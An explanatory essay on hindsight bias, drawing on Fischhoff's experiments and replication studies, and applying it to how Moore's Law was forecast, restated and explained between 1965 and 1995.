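# Hindsight bias in explaining and forecasting technological trends

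## What hindsight bias is and how a trend line is drawn

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Psychologists have looked for it in elections, medical diagnoses, court cases, football matches and quiz answers. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers that discuss it. The bias can easily affect how people see the history of technology too, because they often look back on a technology through a chart, and many such charts show decades of progress as a straight line.

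The best-known trend line of this kind is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the doubling would continue for at least ten years, and he was less sure about anything beyond that. Someone who sees decades of further doublings on a chart today may well conclude that the trend was inevitable. They can reasonably be more certain than Moore was, because they know more, but they would be mistaken to think that Moore or anyone else could have been that certain in 1965.

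### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff devised the classic test of hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he gave students at two Israeli universities accounts, about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know. One account described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two came from the case histories of patients in therapy. Each account came with four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement and a stalemate with one.

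Fischhoff randomly divided the readers of each account into five groups. The Before group read only the account. Each of the four After groups also read a sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the account, with the four estimates adding up to 100%. The averages for the English-speaking students who read about the war were as follows.

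| Outcome | Probability given by the Before group | Probability given by students who believed it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome gained probability in all of them. The gain ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. The groups were small, about 20 students at most, but 24 shifts in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. This fits Fischhoff's name for the effect, creeping determinism, which means a tendency to see a reported outcome as having been *relatively* inevitable, as opposed to the philosophical doctrine that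 whatever happens has to happen.

The ending also changed what the students took to be evidence. In the account, the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those given no ending.

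In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. The instruction helped very little. On average, their figure for the reported outcome was still 9.2 points above the Before group's, which was not a statistically significant change from the original 10.8. In a third experiment, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess the answers of other students who did not. Their guesses were also shifted towards the reported outcome, by an average of 8.7 points. A historian who asks what engineers in 1965 ought to have expected faces much the same task as these students.

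### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Researchers use "hindsight bias" for at least three different things, which Roese and Vohs distinguish. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Felt inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"), and felt foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict ("I knew it would happen").

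To measure memory distortion, a researcher needs a record of the original judgement. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, collected one before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. They asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, they asked the same students, who had not been warned, to reproduce their figures. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they now believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The evidence was much weaker for events the students believed had not happened, where 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, close to what chance alone would produce.

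Most people who comment on an old technological trend never forecast it, so they have no prediction to misremember. They can still feel that the trend was inevitable. Roese and Vohs report that this bias is greater when people can tell a better story about the outcome, which they trace to a habit of oversimplifying cause and effect. People accept that many causes could lead to many different futures, but when they explain the past, they look only for what produced the outcome that occurred. They overlook chance, as well as cases where the same causes were present but the outcome was different.

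People can also feel that an outcome was inevitable without feeling that it was foreseeable. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, cite research on Leipzig's candidacy for the Olympic Games in which people saw the result as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Someone could likewise believe that physics and economics left the chip industry only one path, and that nobody in 1965 could have known it. Roese and Vohs treat the three components as levels that influence one another, and they admit that the evidence for separating them is still sparse.

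Another result they describe is relevant to trends because it concerns timing. In an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese, people gave repeated estimates while a sequence of events unfolded, then tried to reconstruct those estimates after learning the ending. They recalled the shape of their growing confidence fairly well but placed the whole curve too early. The sequences lasted less than a minute, so it is doubtful that the result applies to decades of engineering. If it does, people would remember a trend becoming convincing earlier than it did.

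Pictures may add to the effect. Roese and Vohs describe a study of traffic accidents in which a computer animation more than doubled the bias compared with text and a static diagram. The study only indirectly supports the idea that a smooth trend line strengthens hindsight bias, because it did not test trend charts, and a chart in a book is more like the static diagram than the animation.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

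Researchers usually express the size of the bias as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean *d* of 0.39. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who do not. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, described in its summary as small. That converts to a *d* of about 0.35, close to the later result. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham add that almanac-type quiz questions can produce unusually large effects, which is a reason not to apply laboratory figures directly to technology.

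Results vary more among direct repetitions of Fischhoff's work. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated his second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found the bias again, with a *d* of 0.60, larger than the average in either review. They also repeated an experiment on how people judge the results of scientific studies, from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). With 608 participants, they obtained a *d* of 0.40.

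Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowing the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, they pooled all their comparisons and got a *d* of 0.12, but the interval printed beside it, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided, so the figure needs some caution. The entry for Fischhoff (1975) in the FORRT replication atlas, an online register of repeated studies, lists this attempt as failed, Chen's as successful and a third, by Pinto (2024), as failed. Pinto's study also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words as the Brazilian one, so the two failures may well come from a single project.

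Counting two failures against one success therefore makes the effect look less reliable than it probably is. Chen's sample was about twice the size of the Brazilian one, and the two meta-analyses draw on a much wider set of experiments. However, 83 of the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues pooled were published, and journals have tended to favour positive results. The evidence best fits a real, moderate effect that varies a good deal with the task and perhaps with the population.

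A moderate shift can still matter a lot when a decision depends on a threshold. Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had not hired a watchman for a drawbridge. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to call for precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. With an explicit warning against hindsight, the figure was 56%. The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

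### What one may learn from an outcome

One objection to the idea of hindsight bias is that outcomes carry information, so a sensible person changes their mind after learning them. Fischhoff and Beyth conceded this point using the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, returning each to the urn, and gets two of each colour, so they estimate a 50% chance that the next ball will be blue. The fifth ball is blue, so they should now raise their estimate for blue above 50%, and doing so is not biased.

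The same reasoning works for a trend. Suppose that a trend is either robust, with a 90% chance of lasting another decade, or fragile, with a 30% chance, and that a forecaster in 1965 thinks the two equally likely. The forecast is the average:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

Ten years pass and the trend has lasted. Robust trends last more often than fragile ones, so the survival counts as evidence of robustness. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that this trend is robust becomes

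(0.5 × 90%) / 60% = 75%.

The forecast for the following decade is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, which also comes to 75%. (That the two figures coincide is an accident of the numbers.)

In 1975, then, the forecaster should be more confident about the next decade than they were in 1965 about the decade that followed. The 1965 forecast was still 60%, and it was a good one given what anybody knew at the time. Remembering it as 75%, or blaming a colleague who said 60%, is hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs likewise say that people should use knowledge gained from an outcome in current and future plans, but that it misleads them when they use it to judge a decision made without it.

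If the trend survives a second decade, the chance that it is robust rises to 90%, and the chance that it will last another decade rises to 84%. That forecast never exceeds 90%, however long the trend lasts, because even a robust trend can stop. In 1965, the two decades of unbroken progress that a person sees in hindsight had only a 45% chance of happening (60% × 75%).

Fischhoff's first experiment cannot separate bias from learning of this sort, since a student who reads that the Gurkhas won may reasonably infer something about mountain warfare. The second and third experiments separate them better, as participants had to give the judgement of someone who had not heard the result. The Nixon study separates them most clearly, because the students' original figures were on paper and no new information could alter them. Learning and bias also occur together in the same person. Kreis, Hermann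 and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, describe earlier work in which people who learned true values misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth and also made better estimates for new objects.

### Drawing the line

Much of people's confidence in technological trends comes from how they plot them. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as long as the step from 9,000 to 10,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as long as the step from 16,000 to 32,000. A quantity that doubles at a constant interval therefore makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while on an ordinary axis it makes a curve that looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply.

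The interval is the doubling time. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has doubling time T, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the number of components on a chip grows from 1,000 to 64,000 in twelve years, it has doubled six times, so the doubling time is two years.

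Real measurements scatter, so the analyst has to fit a trend line to them. In the usual method, least squares, the analyst takes the logarithm of each measurement and finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Analysts often report the quality of the fit as R², the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, which equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

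A high R² means that a trend line fits past data closely. Extrapolation, which extends the line beyond the data, also assumes that whatever produced the growth will continue to produce it at the same rate, and a good fit doesn't establish that. For example, growth that follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling, but its early stretch is almost indistinguishable from steady doubling. The table compares steady doubling with the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, for a hypothetical technology that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling. In a logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached.

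| Time elapsed, in initial doubling times | Straight trend line, as % of the ceiling | S-curve, as % of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 102 | 51 |
| 15 | 3,277 | 97 |

After five doubling times the technology has grown about thirtyfold, and the two curves differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten the straight line is too high by a factor of two, and after fifteen by a factor of more than thirty. A forecaster who expects a ceiling can also fit an S-curve to the same early data equally well, but the forecast will be far too low if the ceiling does not exist or is much higher. Choosing between the curves requires knowledge from outside the chart, such as what the physical limits are or what buyers will pay for.

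Even where the straight line is the right shape, small errors in its slope compound. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 1,024-fold in twenty years, while one that doubles every two and a half years grows 256-fold. The logarithmic axis also makes misses look smaller than they are. If each gridline marks a factor of ten, a point above the trend line by a tenth of the distance between gridlines is 26% too high, yet easy to overlook.

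### Selection on the outcome

How a trend was selected matters, as well as what people do with it. Selection on the outcome means choosing data points, measures or technologies because of how they turned out. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and pushing the defeated ones into the background.

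The earlier example shows how large this effect can be. If 100 technologies were all improving steadily in 1965, half with robust trends and half with fragile ones, about 45 of the trends would still be going in 1985, some 40 of them robust and the rest fragile but lucky. An author who writes a book about great technological trends that year will pick from these 45. Every chart in the book shows an unbroken line, the figures are all correct, and nobody has misremembered a forecast. Yet a reader who generalises from the book will think that steady trends nearly always last twenty years, when fewer than half did. The reader may fairly expect the surviving trends to do well, since most of them are robust. But for a new technology about which nothing is known yet, the right forecast is still a 60% chance that its trend will last the next decade.

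Selection can also occur within a single technology. Engineers can describe a machine by its speed, price, size, energy use or reliability, and a historian can decide afterwards which measure mattered. If each of five independent measures had a 45% chance of improving steadily for twenty years, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. Measures of one technology tend to rise and stall together, so the real chance is lower, but someone who checks enough measures will often find a straight line. Choosing the starting year and which models to plot gives similar freedom. Remembering old forecasts perfectly would not prevent this selection. Researchers have to choose the technologies and measures before anyone looks at how they turned out, and include the trends that stopped.

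## How Moore's Law was stated and restated, 1965 to 1995

Moore's Law is the standard example of a technological trend that someone predicted. Moore published his forecasts, so anyone can check them. Between 1965 and 1995, people came to use the name for several different trends, with doubling times ranging from one year to more than two years, and later writers often treated these as one prediction that had been right from the start.

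### The forecast of 1965

In 1965 Moore was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to predict the next ten years of his industry for its 35th anniversary issue. Integrated circuits, which carry several electronic components on one piece of silicon, were only a few years old, and many customers preferred to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that he had wanted to show that the technology had a future and had not expected his estimate to be precise.

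In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reasoned that a simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it carries, so each added component lowers the cost per component. Past a certain number, though, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. A graph of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped, with its lowest point at the number that makes each component cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, and his graph showed about ten for 1962. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

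Moore then plotted how many components real circuits contained. He assumed that the most complex circuit on sale would never be much larger than the cheapest size, because costs rose so steeply beyond it. The Computer History Museum's *1965* dates the five points on his plot to 1959–1964. The first was a single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959. The last was a circuit of 50 to 60 components, which Moore later said he had plotted for 1965. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), about 60 components then fitted on a chip "at least in the laboratory".

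On a logarithmic axis the points lay close to a straight line that doubled every year. One component in 1959 is 2⁰, and six doublings later, in 1965, the line reaches 2⁶, or 64. Moore extended it for another ten years:

64 × 2¹⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

Moore rounded his forecast for 1975 to 65,000 components. He extrapolated ten years from six years of data, and one of his five data points was not an integrated circuit.

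The U-shaped curves in the same article support a lower forecast. The cheapest circuit size had grown from about 10 to 50 components in three years, and fivefold growth every three years would have led to about 10,700 components in 1975. Moore's figure of 1,000 for 1970 is only half of the 2,048 on his yearly-doubling line. For his forecasts for 1970 and 1975 to both come true, the number of components would have had to double every 14 months until 1970 and every 10 months after that. Moore was open about how rough the estimates were. A careful reader in 1965 could have taken anything from 10,000 to 65,000 from the article, and people remember the higher number because it turned out to be closer.

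Moore also argued that a 65,000-component chip was physically possible. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly all such chips work, and thought that only engineering effort was needed.

### How close the forecast came

In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, reviewed his forecast at an engineering conference. His example of the most complex chip was a new charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores bits as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of cells. It held 16,384 bits, which Moore counted as about 32,000 components. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) describes the forecast as "only a factor of two off". Moore had predicted ten doublings in ten years, and the industry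 achieved nine, or one about every 13 months.

Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher at the European Commission, was harsher. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he calls the forecast wrong because nobody made a chip with 65,000 components in 1975. He adds that the CCD was not typical, because Intel stopped making it within months, and that Intel's 8080 processor of the time had only 4,500 transistors.

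These objections are fair, but they do not weaken the forecast much. A factor of two is small in a forecast of thousandfold growth. The comparison also holds without the CCD, because Tuomi himself mentions another Intel chip of 1975, a 16-kilobit DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the usual working memory of a computer). It had about 16,384 transistors and as many capacitors, so it also had some 32,000 components.

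Tuomi's stronger point is that Moore changed what he was measuring. In 1965 Moore forecast the number of components in a circuit at which the cost per component would be lowest. In 1975 he plotted the most complex chips he could find and did not mention the change. The CCD probably wasn't the cheapest way to make a component, so the forecast as originally worded may have missed by more than a factor of two.

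### The revision of 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) also attributed the growth since 1959 to three factors, which multiply together. The last column of the table converts these factors into doublings so that they can be added.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 |
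| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore measured the contributions of larger chips and finer lines to the growth in components per chip, and attributed the remainder to cleverness. Larger chips accounted for a 20-fold increase and finer lines for a 32-fold increase, or 640-fold together. Dividing the total growth of 65,000-fold by 640 left a factor of about 100 for cleverness. But he took the 65,000 from his trend line, and the CCD had only half that many components, so Tuomi accuses him of explaining a chip that did not exist. With the real number, the remainder is about 50, or 5.7 doublings, which would still make cleverness the largest of the three factors.

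The breakdown also shows that the industry got near 65,000 components per chip in a different way from the one Moore had described in 1965. He had said that existing line widths would be fine enough if the chip covered a quarter of a square inch. Instead, lines had shrunk from about 25 micrometres to 5, and chips were much smaller than he had assumed. He now expected even the largest chips of 1980 to cover only about 0.09 square inches.

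Moore used "cleverness" to mean better layouts and devices, which left less of the chip's surface unused. The cells in a CCD sit side by side with almost no space between them, so he thought this source of growth was nearly exhausted and could add at most another factor of four. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the old rates. He concluded that growth would slow, and that the number of components might double about every two years "by the end of the decade."

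His own figures imply a slightly faster pace. Larger chips and finer lines had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months.

Moore forecast that the slowdown would not come until the end of the decade because he knew what Intel was developing. It had a 64-kilobit CCD almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one, and these would have kept the industry on the old trend for a few more years. Then engineers discovered that memory chips were losing bits at random. They traced the errors to alpha particles, a form of radiation from the packaging, which released enough charge in the silicon to destroy the stored information. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, and Intel never sold the larger ones as memories.

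The slowdown began at once. By Tuomi's dates, Intel brought out its first 64-kilobit memory chip in 1979, four years after the 16-kilobit ones. Capacity had grown fourfold in that time, doubling every two years, whereas yearly doubling would have increased it sixteenfold.

In 1995 Moore said that he should have trusted his calculation, and that he had gone wrong by relying on "too much information". The later record supports the calculation. He expected the 64-megabit DRAM to go on sale in 1995 or soon after, and an increase from 16 kilobits in 1975 to 64 megabits in 1995 is twelve doublings in twenty years, or one every 20 months.

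This lesson for forecasters, however, depends on hindsight. Inside knowledge had helped Moore in 1965, when the last point on his graph was a circuit still under development. Nobody in 1975 could have known that alpha particles would make the same kind of knowledge misleading. Moore foresaw the cause of the slowdown and roughly its size but got the date wrong, though later accounts often say simply that he foresaw it.

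### One name for several trends

Moore credits the name "Moore's Law" to Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology. Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, brought it to a wider public in 1977 with articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. He illustrated them with Moore's graphs from 1975 and added no newer chips. Moore had written that his main graph showed "complex integrated circuits", but in the *Science* caption Noyce wrote only of "circuit complexity", as though the points represented chips in general.

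The difference matters because Moore's graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. He explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find any product from those years that came near the limit of what was possible. Manufacturing had improved faster than anyone could design chips to use it. According to Tuomi, one obstacle was that a chip's package could hold only so many connecting wires. Another was that customers wanted hundreds of different designs in tiny quantities, which made each one expensive. Pocket calculators and memory chips, which sold in large numbers, got the industry out of this difficulty.

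Leaving those years blank was legitimate if the graph shows what factories could have made at the lowest cost per component, because the chips on sale were a poor guide to that and there is no data for those years. If it instead shows the most complex chip on sale each year, every year has a data point, and leaving out the years that fell below the line is selection on the outcome. Precise component counts for those chips are hard to find, but Moore's explanation implies that they would have made the graph much less regular. Either way, the four years directly after his forecast provide no evidence for it.

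Noyce's readers saw almost twenty years of apparently unbroken growth. By 1981 other writers were widely copying and quoting his graphs. His articles came early and reached many people, though this does not prove that they created the popular idea of Moore's Law.

The measure continued to change. Memory chips have a simple repeating structure and pack components more tightly than processors do, so they came to dominate the graph in the late 1970s. By the early 1980s people described Moore's Law as a rule about DRAM. As processors became more important, writers added them to the graph, measuring them first by number of transistors and then by speed. In 1995 Moore plotted only memory chips and processors. He also remarked that people now applied his name to almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

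| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Popular version, 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | 102-fold |
| Popular versions, 1990s | Processor power, or computing power for a fixed price | 18 months | 102-fold |
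| Curve fitted to DRAM chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre | 26 months | 25-fold |

The best-known doubling period, 18 months, is the hardest to trace. In 2002 Intel's website attributed it to the 1965 article. Moore denied it: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He said a colleague at Intel had combined the two-year doubling of components with the rising speed of processors. Tuomi doubts this because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when processor speeds were rising slowly. He also found that Moore had mentioned 18 to 24 months in a 1997 speech, though for processor performance rather than the number of components.

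The 26-month figure comes from the densities of 43 DRAM chips. The fitted curve accounts for 76% of the variation, so it describes the period fairly well, but nobody had predicted 26 months. Moore had said only that the new rate "might approximate" two years, so a range of results could count as success. The figure also covers only density, whereas Moore had always included growth in chip size. Memory per chip doubled about every 20 months.

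### Tuomi's test

Tuomi checked the popular versions against published data, mostly for Intel's processors. The first, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. If the number had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion, roughly 35 times the actual number. If it had doubled every two years, the Pentium 4 would have had 52 million, only about 10 million more than it did.

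Between those two dates, growth was much less even. Tuomi fitted trend lines to all Intel's processors up to the late 1990s and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade. After the 80386 family appeared in the 1980s, the doubling time was 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it was 54 months. In 1997 the Pentium II had 7.5 million transistors, compared with 18 million on the line for doubling every two years.

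The transistor count then caught up quickly, partly because Intel began to put more memory on the same chip as the processor. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and another, released a couple of months later, had 19 million. The increase came from added memory rather than a comparable improvement in chip-making. A trend line that ends in 2000 fits the two-year version of Moore's Law well largely because what was counted as part of a processor had changed.

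Tuomi also shows how much depends on the date given to a chip. The 16-kilobit DRAM belongs in 1976 if it is dated by when it became available, but perhaps in 1983 if it is dated by when sales peaked and production was presumably cheapest. With a doubling every two years, those seven years amount to a factor of about 11. Most graphs of Moore's Law come without an explanation of how the chips were dated, and someone who can choose between such dates can make the points fit a straight line more closely.

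Tuomi's test of the price version is less reliable, because he converts yearly price falls into halving times incorrectly. He cites a study by Berndt and colleagues, which found that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi says that prices therefore halved every 24 months. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months, so on this estimate computers were getting cheaper slightly faster than in the popular version.

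The same study found that prices fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, halving every 42 months, which is far too slow for the price version of Moore's Law. Another economist, Pakes, estimated that they fell only 17% a year in the late 1990s. Whether the price version holds for that later period depends on how economists adjust for quality.

### Which claims survive

Tuomi concludes that Moore's Law "never was valid". That is right about the common claim that Moore stated a law in 1965 and the industry followed it for decades. If the number of components had kept doubling every year, a chip in 1995 would have had 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. The 64-megabit DRAM had about 134 million if each bit counts as two components, so a forecast of yearly doubling was too high by a factor of about 500. The claim that growth was unbroken is also wrong, because of the missing years in the 1960s and the uneven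 record of processors.

The 18-month figure does not come from Moore's forecasts. It is badly wrong for processors but roughly right for memory, where IEEE Spectrum also puts the doubling time at about 18 months.

Moore's original 1965 forecast holds up well. He predicted how many components a chip would have in 1975, and the most complex chips came within a factor of two of his number. Hindsight cannot explain that success because he published the forecast ten years ahead, but luck may have contributed, since he had few data points and his cost curves pointed to a much lower number. His 1975 forecast of a slower rate was also close, except for the timing of the slowdown.

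The evidence also supports the broader claim that chips improved roughly exponentially for decades. Memory chip capacity doubled twelve times in the twenty years to 1995, and the number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled about fourteen times between 1971 and 2000. The cost of a transistor fell by seven orders of magnitude over 34 years, according to *Moore's Law* (2007), a review in *Microscopy Today*. Tuomi's criticisms show that the rate varied and that some graphs exaggerate how regular it was, but they do not refute growth on this scale.

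The record gives little support to the idea that anyone could have foreseen all this in 1965. The steadiest trend Moore examined, the increase in density from finer lines, had stayed on almost the same exponential for 35 years, yet he said in 1995 that it had been hard to predict with any confidence. In an interview two years later, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said the industry had pushed optical methods of printing circuits further than he would ever have imagined.

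Moore was just as cautious about the future. The industry's official plan in 1995 projected finer lines until 2010, but he said he had no idea what would happen below 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that he and others had once had similar doubts about getting below one micrometre and had been wrong.

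## Why chips kept improving: the competing explanations

Moore's cost curves explained why engineers would put more components on a chip, but not why the number should keep doubling for decades. Engineers, historians and economists have since offered at least six explanations, several of which can be true together. An explanation of why chips could keep improving may not explain why the number of components doubled about every two years instead of every five, or why progress was fairly steady. Most of the explanations were proposed after decades of success, when anyone looking for causes already knew the outcome.

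### Belief in the trend

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), argues that steady technological trends are partly self-fulfilling prophecies, because people act on the forecasts and so help make them true. His main example is the supercomputer industry, where people broadly agreed from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s on how quickly speeds would rise. A typical estimate was tenfold every five years, or a doubling about every 18 months. Designers used such estimates to work out how fast their next machine had to be to match its competitors.

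The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. After consulting a chip specialist, he expected faster chips to provide a factor of about four, and he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors in parallel. The expected rate of improvement also discouraged designers from aiming higher, because that would raise both the risk of failure and the price of the machine, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. An expectation that discourages people from going either slower or faster would make progress steady, and most of the other explanations do not account for that steadiness.

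MacKenzie accepts that many widely held predictions fail and that the material world limits which trends people can sustain, so he does not claim that belief alone can sustain a trend. His evidence on chips is also thin. He had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the best-known supercomputer designer, and he knew of almost no published research on the causes of Moore's Law.

For chips, the best evidence comes from people in the industry. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, collected several of their statements in "Was Moore's Law Inevitable?", a 2009 post on his blog, The Technium. Carver Mead, who named the law, told an interviewer that "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief". Moore said in 1996 that companies knew they would fall behind if they left the curve, "so it sort of drives itself."

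Both men were describing an industry that had already succeeded, and shared belief cannot explain how the trend began. In 1964, a year before Moore's article, executives from the leading chip companies made predictions at a conference in New York. One expected the industry to produce 750 million logic gates (the basic circuits of a computer) a year by about 1974. Another expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. A third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore later pointed out that, if all three were right, the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000.

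Moore had thought the first forecast perceptive and the second ridiculous, but the industry went far beyond the first and reached the second. Executives who disagreed this much had no common expectation to fulfil. Moore also recalled in 2005 that he did not think anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. His memory may be unreliable, but it suggests that belief became an important cause only after chips had been improving exponentially for well over a decade.

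### The roadmaps

In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, turned the expectation into a schedule. Its national technology roadmap, and the international one that followed, set out what chip makers would need and when. The head of Rohm and Haas, which supplied materials to the industry, said the roadmap specified how new materials had to perform and by what date.

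In *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why suppliers needed such a schedule. Making a chip takes many steps, and a change to one often requires changes to those before and after it. Companies that supply the machines and materials for each step must start work long before the new chips exist, without knowing everything the others are doing. A common target lets them prepare for the same date.

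Chip makers had also come to depend more on outsiders. Moore kept the researchers at Fairchild and Intel close to the factory floor, where they could turn results into products within months. Intel left long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA, and as other chip makers copied it, more of that work moved to universities, equipment makers and government programmes. Mody cites another historian, David Brock, who compared Moore's Law to a law passed by Congress. The leading companies and institutions had in effect agreed to follow Moore's Law because it helped them coordinate.

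Some evidence suggests that such planning could change the pace. Moore recalled that once companies recognised that a new manufacturing process arrived every three years, they began introducing one every two years to get ahead of the competition. "We changed the slope," he said. If each process doubles transistor density, that change raises growth over ten years from tenfold to 32-fold.

However, the roadmaps came too late to explain the first thirty years, and setting a date did not guarantee that anyone would meet it. The industry planned to introduce extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns using light of a much shorter wavelength, as early as 2004, but it was still not ready in 2015. Chip makers kept shrinking transistors by using their older machines to print some layers in two passes, which took twice as long.

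### A tool for Fairchild and Intel

Another historian, Christophe Lécuyer, argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore deliberately promoted the belief. In his account, Moore designed the law as a tool for improving products and manufacturing, selling Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beating other companies. Because Intel could keep to the trend only if its suppliers developed the right materials and machines, Moore and his closest associates publicised the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps. Lécuyer concludes that this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. His sources include Moore's papers at Stanford and interviews with former Intel employees.

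Mead's recollections support him. Mead travelled to companies, universities and the military to persuade people that transistors could keep shrinking, and before each trip he collected the latest version of Moore's graph. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) reports, however, that Moore said he could not even utter the term "Moore's Law" for a long time. The two accounts are compatible, since Moore could have promoted the graph without using the name. If Moore did promote the forecast to win business, he may have played this down later. A historian who knows how influential the forecast became may also see more planning in its early use than there was.

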